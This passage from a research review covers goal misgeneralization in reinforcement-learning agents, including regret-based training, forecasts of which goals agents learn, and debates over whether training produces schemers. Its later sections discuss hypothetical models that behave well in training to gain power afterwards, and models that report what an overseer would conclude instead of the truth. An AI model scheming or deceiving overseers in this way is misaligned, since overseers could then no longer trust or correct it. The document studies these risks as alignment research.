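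The agent still follows a rule in the broad sense, because its network computes the probability of each action from the image of the maze. The rule may be "head for the top right until the cheese is close, then go to it". This fits the training mazes, where the cheese was always near that corner. It takes more words to state than "go to the cheese", but it may be easier for a network to learn in stages, since heading for the top right helps even before the network can locate the cheese.

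However, no rule this short seems to describe the agent well. Always guessing that it will reach the cheese is wrong 28.6% of the time, and predicting from the three distances is still wrong 17.6% of the time. The objection therefore seems right about goals that fit in a sentence, but a longer description might still predict the agent's choices.

### Choosing levels by regret

In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels was enough to prevent most failures. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how rare such levels can be and still prevent failures in three maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still lose reward.

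Standard training draws levels at random from a fixed source. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels, so its average loss is at most 0.01. If training stops once an agent's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop with this agent. In a new setting where 90% of levels are distinguishing and the agent loses at least 0.5 on each of them, its average loss would be at least 0.45.

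This argument shows only that standard training can produce the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for training environments that are completely ambiguous between two goals.

The alternative is to choose levels by *regret*, the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. The table shows three mazes for an agent that always goes to the corner and stays there. The cheese is worth slightly less the longer the agent takes to reach it, falling to 0.98 after about 20 steps.

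| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| cheese elsewhere | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary chooses the second maze, even if such mazes are rare in the original source. An adversary that selected for low scores could just as easily choose the third, which teaches the agent nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels by low scores, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the stored levels in most versions of the cheese-in-the-corner game, and the agents failed even on ordinary mazes.

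The paper also proves a guarantee for ideal regret training. If the agent can see the whole level, one policy could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. An agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of that minimum scores, on average, at most 0.01 below perfect play on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen, including mixtures made up entirely of distinguishing levels.

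Practical methods only approximate this adversary. One stores levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. Another also edits the stored levels, for example by moving walls. The researchers compared both methods with standard training, testing each with exact regret and with an estimate. The second column below shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels the agent needed to learn the intended goal under standard training.

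| Game | Standard training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| cheese, usually in the corner | 10% | every version worked at 1%, and some below that |
| cheese, usually on a dish | 1% | worked at smaller shares |
| keys and chests | 10% | depended on how the method measured regret |

The editing method with exact regret did well in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. In the dish game, longer standard training eventually produced the intended goal when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, but at smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps still didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

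Most versions of regret-based training failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because they found too few of them. When the source of levels had none, the editing method worked only if its edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese. Some agents still handled certain cheese positions badly after this training. Regret-based training requires a game that can produce levels that expose the proxy goal, and a reward that is correct on those levels, but researchers don't have to know the proxy goal in advance.

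Calculating exact regret requires the best possible score on each level. The researchers could compute that score for these small games, but it is rarely available elsewhere. The estimate of regret instead used the highest score the agent had ever achieved on the level. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one chest. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is about 0, although it could have opened two more. In the key game, the editing method did worse than standard training when it used this estimate.

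The dish game also shows that equally long rules can differ in how easily an agent learns them. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the dish" are the same length, and the maze's rules are the same for both objects. The agent received the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical grids marking the dish. When the researchers used only one grid for the dish, standard training was fairly reliable even when few levels distinguished the two goals. Extra copies made the agent much more likely to go to the dish, although they added no information and did not lengthen the rule in ordinary language. Image classifiers likewise relied more on a feature when researchers amplified it. The regret-based methods did about equally well with any number of copies, probably because an agent that ignores the cheese has high regret regardless of what made the dish easier to learn.

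## Predicting which goal will be learned

Researchers explained the unintended goals in CoinRun and similar games after watching the agents play. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use a description of agents' training to predict what they would do in new situations.

Each agent learned to reach an object in a picture of an 8 × 8 maze. The object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring. The agent earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for every other step. If the object was always a red cross, "go to the red object" and "go to the cross" earned the same score, so the score could not determine which rule the agent learned.

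Some agents trained on one object for 3 million steps. Others did the same and then trained on a second object for another 3 million. In some cases the training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. The researchers trained 298 agents in all, then put each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first, if either. They used 24 kinds of object, some in a colour or shape that had never been a goal, which made 276 pairs. Each agent ran through 100 mazes for each pair.

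### What the agents preferred

Training on a single object doesn't require an agent to rank other objects consistently. It could have preferred rings to crosses, crosses to diamonds and diamonds to rings. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, as chess ratings do for players. The probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is then

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

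They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7% of these remaining pairs, excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. So 24 scores were enough to summarize most of an agent's choices in 276 kinds of maze.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, but the size of the effect depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of the colours and shapes used as goals.

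Early goals persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage.

If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. After training on a red cross, an agent that had already trained on another red object valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. This is gradient starvation across two stages of training, because the agent with earlier training could already reach the cross by going to whatever was red and so had less to gain from learning about its shape.

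### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's forecasting method replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. A policy gradient method trains an agent by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that increases its expected reward. Brown and Young do the same to their ten hidden, or "latent", numbers, and call the method *latent policy gradients*. It works as follows:

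1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten features (four colours and six shapes), with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each one it lacks.
2. Calculate the object's value from φ and the ten latent numbers, w.
3. Convert the value into the probability that the agent goes to the object.
4. Simulate training by adjusting w in 100 small steps that make the agent more likely to reach the goal object.
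5. If there is a second stage, continue from the w that the first stage produced.
6. Use the final w to predict the agent's choice between any two objects.

The value formula is

V = φ · Sw

S is a *saliency matrix*, a table of fixed numbers that determines how quickly training on an object raises the value of each feature. It also allows for confusion between features, because training on one shape can make an agent value another shape more or less. If only one object is present, the probability that the agent goes to it is

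P = e^V / (1 + e^V)

The simulated training maximizes P plus τ times the *entropy* of the choice, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to go to the object or not. The entropy term limits how reliable the simulated agent becomes, because training stops changing w when V reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives V = 1.43 and P = 81%.

The method needs 57 fixed numbers: the 55 entries of S, the value of τ, and a starting value for w. The researchers chose the numbers that best reproduced the agents' observed choices, and used the same 57 for every agent.

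### The nearest solution

Suppose that only two features matter, red and cross, and that the agent doesn't confuse them. The fitted strengths of these features are 4.52 for red and 8.88 for cross. In this simplified case, the entries in S are the square roots of the strengths, so the value of a red cross is

V = 2.13 × w_red + 2.98 × w_cross

Training has to bring this to 1.43. All the solutions lie on a straight line on a graph of w_red against w_cross. One solution has w_red at 0.67 and w_cross at 0, so the agent values only red. Another has w_red at 0 and w_cross at 0.48, so the agent values only crosses. Both agents would be equally good at reaching the red cross.

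Gradient ascent moves w at right angles to the line, so w ends at the point on the line nearest to where it started. From (0, 0) it reaches about (0.23, 0.32). The red feature then contributes 0.48 to the value and the cross feature 0.95, in proportion to their strengths. With more features, the line becomes a *hyperplane*, a flat surface in more dimensions, and training *projects* w onto it. A second goal has its own hyperplane, and the second stage of training projects w onto that one from where the first stage left it.

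In this picture of strict underdetermination, the line contains the solutions that fit the training equally well. Salience sets the line's slope, and the agent's history sets the starting point. The table adds diamonds, with a strength of 3.50, and shows the value of each feature after three kinds of training. The last column gives the probability that an agent chooses a blue cross over a red ring, given that it goes to one of them and that blue and rings have no value.

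| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Chooses blue cross over red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 | 61% |
| red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 35% |
| red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 48% |

In the second row, the agent already values red at 0.81 when the second stage begins. Training then has to add only another 0.63 to the value of the red cross, and red and cross share this increase in proportion to their strengths. The agent therefore prefers red objects to crosses, although its latest training was the same as that of the agent in the first row. The simplification does not cause this reversal, since using all 57 fitted numbers gives 87% and 35% for the first two probabilities.

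The method resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning from the 1970s. In that model, an animal that already expects a reward after one signal learns little about a second signal that later accompanies the first.

### How good were the forecasts?

Brown and Young compared their method with simpler predictors. In the table, "error" measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, so lower is better. The first error column is for agents whose training histories they held out when fitting the method. The second is for agents with two training stages, with the method fitted only to agents with one. The last column shows how often each predictor chose the right object when fitted to all the agents.

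| Predictor | Error, held-out histories | Error, one stage to two | Right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| adds feature combinations but no confusion | 0.164 | 0.201 | 85.6% |
| no confusion between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
| considers only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

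Knowing about the earlier stage clearly helps predict which goal will be learned. Knowing which stage came first adds little on average, and the difference in held-out error between the first two rows is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Order has a large effect in some cases where the goals share a feature, but these cases account for a small part of the variation.

The full method's accuracy falls from 87.7% to 79.0% when we count only the mazes in which the agent reached one of the objects. Part of its success therefore comes from predicting how often an agent will reach any object.

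No method that adds up separate values for colour and shape could fit these agents perfectly. The researchers fitted such values directly to each agent's choices and estimated that the lowest possible error for these methods was 0.125. Compared with assigning equal probabilities, the full method achieved about 89% of the possible reduction in error, using only 57 shared numbers.

However, the forecasts rely on measurements from very similar agents. Estimating the strength of "cross" requires training agents on crosses and watching what they do in unfamiliar mazes. The test on two-stage agents goes further, but it used the same objects, mazes, network and training algorithm. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each history, so their study can't show how often different random seeds would lead to opposite rules, as they sometimes did in the grammar experiments.

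### Equally short, unequally salient

"Go to the red object" and "go to the cross" are about equally long in English. A program that worked from the pixels would probably be shorter for red, because it could check a single colour value instead of comparing several pixels. So description length in ordinary languages predicts a tie or a preference for red, but agents trained on a red cross preferred crosses.

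The reversal in the second row of the earlier table is also hard to explain with a fixed language, because the lengths of "red" and "cross" in that language don't depend on whether the agent once trained on a red diamond. Description length can explain the reversal only if we measure it for a particular network at a particular point in its training, as prequential code length does. Brown and Young did not measure prequential code length, and none of their simpler predictors uses description length.

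Saliences measured in one setting are probably not a good guide to another either. Brown and Young relate the preference for shape to earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. But Scimeca and colleagues found that a convolutional network relied on colour far more than shape, and the maze agent of Langosco and colleagues went to a yellow gem instead of a red line. The images, networks and tasks all differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

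### A forecast from description length

Marty and colleagues successfully predicted which feature an image classifier would use by measuring each rule's length separately. A similar forecast for an agent's goal would have four steps:

1. List goals that would earn full or nearly full reward in training.
2. Measure how costly each one is for this network to learn, using levels in which only that goal earns a reward.
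3. Add the cost of any reward that each goal would lose in the real training levels, and pick the goal with the lowest total.
4. Train many copies on the real levels and test them where the goals lead to different behaviour.

Even in CoinRun, a list of candidate goals can be incomplete. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, the post that connects simple goals with larger volumes of weight space, compares "pick up coin and go to end of level" with "go to end of level" and mentions "always travel to the right" only in a footnote. Yet this third goal best matched the agent's behaviour in the test with a permeable wall. A forecaster who considered only the first two goals would have ranked them correctly but missed the third.

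Some agents, like the cheese-seeking agent that Mini and colleagues studied, may not fit any entry on a list of candidate goals. Brown and Young avoid this problem by predicting how strongly an agent prefers each feature instead of naming one goal, but they have to choose the features in advance.

Prequential coding requires labels, so the second step also needs a substitute for them. Researchers could write a program that pursues one of the candidate goals, then have the network predict the program's actions. The total number of bits would measure how hard it is for the network to learn to act on that goal.

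A goal can be short to describe even when the policy for achieving it is long. In chess, "checkmate the opponent" is a short goal, but a program that does it well has to be long or do a lot of calculation. "Capture the most valuable piece you can" takes longer to state but has a much simpler policy. The CoinRun post assumes that simple goals allow simple policies, which is true only if the agent can already work out what to do to achieve a goal. A small network trained from scratch can't do this at the start, so a forecast for it should probably compare the policies rather than the goals.

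The third step adds bits to points of lost reward, so it needs an exchange rate between them. Suppose "get the coin" takes 250 more bits to specify than "keep moving right". If the coin is misplaced in 2% of levels, moving right loses at most 0.2 points per level on average. At 1 bit per point, the coin goal has the lower total after about 1,250 levels. At 0.01 bits per point, that takes about 125,000 levels. Image classifiers don't need an exchange rate, because the probability they give each label already determines a loss in bits.

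The training method sometimes suggests how much evidence a point of reward provides. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, note that reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy works like Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The strength of the penalty therefore determines how strong that evidence is per point of reward. Without such a penalty, a forecaster would have to estimate this from other agents.

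A forecast that compares only the final solutions also leaves out how training reaches them. A commenter on the CoinRun post suggests that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than which solution is simplest, and that researchers could study which habits have the steepest gradients at the start. The results on early goals support this. "Keep moving right" earns some reward long before an agent can recognize a coin, and once it earns nearly all the available reward, there is little pressure to replace it.

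The post proposes randomly changing a trained network's weights and briefly retraining it, many times. Solutions that take up more of weight space should appear more often. Scimeca and colleagues did something similar with classifiers. Another proposal is to give a random set of the network's units new weights and see how easily the behaviour breaks, on the theory that a complex goal relies on more of the network. The post acknowledges that this would be a very indirect test.

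### What ambiguous training leaves open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), proves that rewarding good behaviour alone cannot rule out every unintended goal when the training environments are ambiguous. If it could, we would not need to predict which goal a model will learn. The paper calls training *ambiguous* between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training environment. It calls an agent *robustly capable* if it acts in the best way for some goal under every change to the environment it might face.

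Suppose a training method may produce any agent that is robustly capable in the training environments, and training is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal that differs substantially elsewhere. An agent that pursues the other goal everywhere does as well as possible in training, so the method may produce this agent, which would then pursue the other goal in new environments.

The researchers apply this to honesty. An agent learns to say whether code is correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" fit the training equally well. They differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The researchers prove that if the engineer would make mistakes on other code, even perfect feedback in training does not guarantee an honest agent.

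The result is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Every robustly capable agent then gives the answers the engineer would give, because honest answers sometimes lose reward. This is a case of near underdetermination in which the unintended rule fits the data better than the intended one, as with the ink marks around skin lesions.

The impossibility result for perfect feedback shows that training may produce an unintended agent, but it doesn't give the probability. It assumes that the training method could produce any capable agent, and such a method might still produce the intended one 99.99% of the time. How likely each goal is to be learned therefore depends on the method's inductive bias. The result is also compatible with the guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved for regret-based training, because that guarantee applies when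 the adversary can choose levels on which the goals conflict, so training is no longer ambiguous.

### Does simplicity favour unintended goals in advanced AI?

Some researchers argue that inductive bias will tend to give advanced AI systems unintended goals. An early version of this argument appears in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They consider a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained model that itself searches for plans that score well on an internal objective. Training selects the model only by its output, so objectives that lead to the same output do equally well in training.

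They also give a reason to expect models to learn proxies. A model that pursues the intended objective has to work out which intermediate results would help. Training can spare it this work by making those intermediate results its objective. The agent that collected more keys than it needed may be an example. In a more complex environment, a proxy spares the model more work, and there are more possible proxies to learn. This argument depends more on the amount of computation a goal requires than on the length of its description, so a model could learn a proxy even if it took longer to describe than the intended objective.

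Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, examines an argument that training which favours simple goals could produce *schemers*, his term for models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would help it achieve that goal. A model that behaves well for other reasons needs a more specific goal, such as following instructions honestly. There are therefore many more goals a schemer could have, and the simplest of these would probably be simpler than the intended goal.

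Carlsmith thinks that schemers can probably have simpler goals than non-schemers, but that the difference may be very small. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand its situation, whatever its goal is. Turning one of these concepts into a goal then requires only a "pointer" to it. If a model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit code can give each one a different address. At one weight per bit, choosing the simplest goal instead of an average one would save at most about 50 weights out of a trillion.

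Whether a 50-bit difference in simplicity between two goals is small depends on how training favors simplicity. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that simpler goals free up weights for other purposes, and freeing up 50 weights would make hardly any difference. But under a simplicity prior that halves with each bit, the goal that is 50 bits simpler would be favored by about 10^15 to 1. Carlsmith declines to assume that training follows such a prior.

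An experiment could help measure the effect. Carlsmith asks whether a model that understands both pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, would need more weights to pursue the second. Researchers could train some copies of a language model to choose options that promote pleasure, and others to choose options that promote *wabi-sabi*, and compare the prequential code lengths. They could then train new copies on choices where both concepts favour the same option, and test which one the models learned to promote. Repeating this with many pairs of concepts would show how much a difference of a few bits changes the odds of a model learning one concept rather than the other.

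The simplicity argument also implies that if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a strong enough preference for simplicity would produce models with that goal, even if training had nothing to do with hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this and expects goals to have some connection to training. The maze agents fit that expectation, since their goals mostly involved features of the objects they had trained on. But if relevance to training makes a goal easier to learn, it also makes the intended goal easier to learn, because training rewards that goal.

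A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its long-term goal, and this reasoning takes up space in the model in addition to the goal itself. A model that simply wants to behave well does not need it. Carlsmith identifies this extra reasoning as the main argument against expecting schemers. Here too, a model with a simple goal may need a more complex policy.

### Counting goals

A related argument relies on counting goals instead of measuring them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) sets out the general form of a counting argument: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to scheming, the argument is that many more goals would lead to scheming than to good behaviour for its own sake, so training should usually produce a schemer.

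Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. After 992 training problems, 19,999^99,999,008 functions still fit, and nearly all of them are wrong on almost all the other problems. Yet networks do learn to add. Limited capacity can't explain why networks generalize, because other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data.

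They trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns every possibility equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we count "scheming" and "not scheming" as two cases, each gets 50%, but if we count goals one by one, scheming gets nearly all the probability.

This is a good objection to counting functions, but defenders can count weight settings instead. A commenter on the essay points out that simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights, so a count of settings predicts that networks will generalize. The experiments on random networks support this. Another commenter asks what counting adds once some possibilities are weighted much more heavily than others. The count of settings is a measure of inductive bias, and nobody knows what share of the settings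 would produce schemers.

In a later comment, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two versions of one argument. Byrnes imagines specifying a model with the words "The goal is" and letting the random bits that follow fill in the rest. This specification is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness" and allows many more goals. The counting and simplicity arguments agree if the model stores its goal in a separate place and works equally well with any goal there.

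Belrose and Pope doubt that models will be built that way. They note that training a whole network for one task usually works better than combining reusable parts, and that a part that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for the current one. On their view, a model learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is our summary of the result. In an old philosophical example they use, a frog that snaps at small black dots catches as many flies as a frog that snaps at flies, if nearly all the dots are flies. Belrose and Pope say the frog doesn't need a precise inner goal, as long as it behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

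This view doesn't remove the problem of ambiguity. Whatever we call the frog's goal, we can still put it in a tank with black pellets and observe what it does. The CoinRun agent may also have been no more than a set of learned responses, and it still ran past the coin. The view is a stronger objection to the claim that a model could pursue an arbitrary goal without any loss of skill, which both versions of the scheming argument depend on.

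Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. In their parody, a preference for simplicity should favour a network that memorizes its training data, because it could give a very simple answer, such as 0, to everything else. But the network would need a list of its training cases to determine when to give that answer. For the addition problems, listing the 992 cases takes about 18,000 bits, while a program for addition is short. A schemer would need no such list, because it would pursue the same goal during and after training. It would only have to recognize when its situation had changed.

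They think that networks would find this hard to learn, because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change, and a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it was no longer in training. This fits the results for many networks trained from scratch, but it is less clear whether it holds for large pretrained models. Fine-tuned language models can learn a habit that appears only under one persona prompt, so they can learn to behave differently in different contexts, at least when the signs are obvious.

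Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objections weaken the arguments for scheming, but a figure that low requires strong evidence that training is biased against scheming, and their evidence is brief and indirect. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version of the counting argument, in which the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight because many goals could lead to it and we know little about the biases of training. He admits that this is "not especially principled", and Belrose and Pope say the same reasoning would have justified the same worry about memorizing.

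CoinRun gives some evidence about ordinary misgeneralization, since placing the coin randomly in a few training levels prevented most failures. A commenter on the essay points out that astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those levels, so the agent's bias ruled out nearly all of them. Byrnes replies that the hardest cases to correct would be models that understand they are in training. Such a model could do well on any training level while pursuing any goal, so adding distinguishing levels would not reveal its goal. The CoinRun agent was far from capable of this, so its response to the randomly placed coins is weak evidence about models that are.
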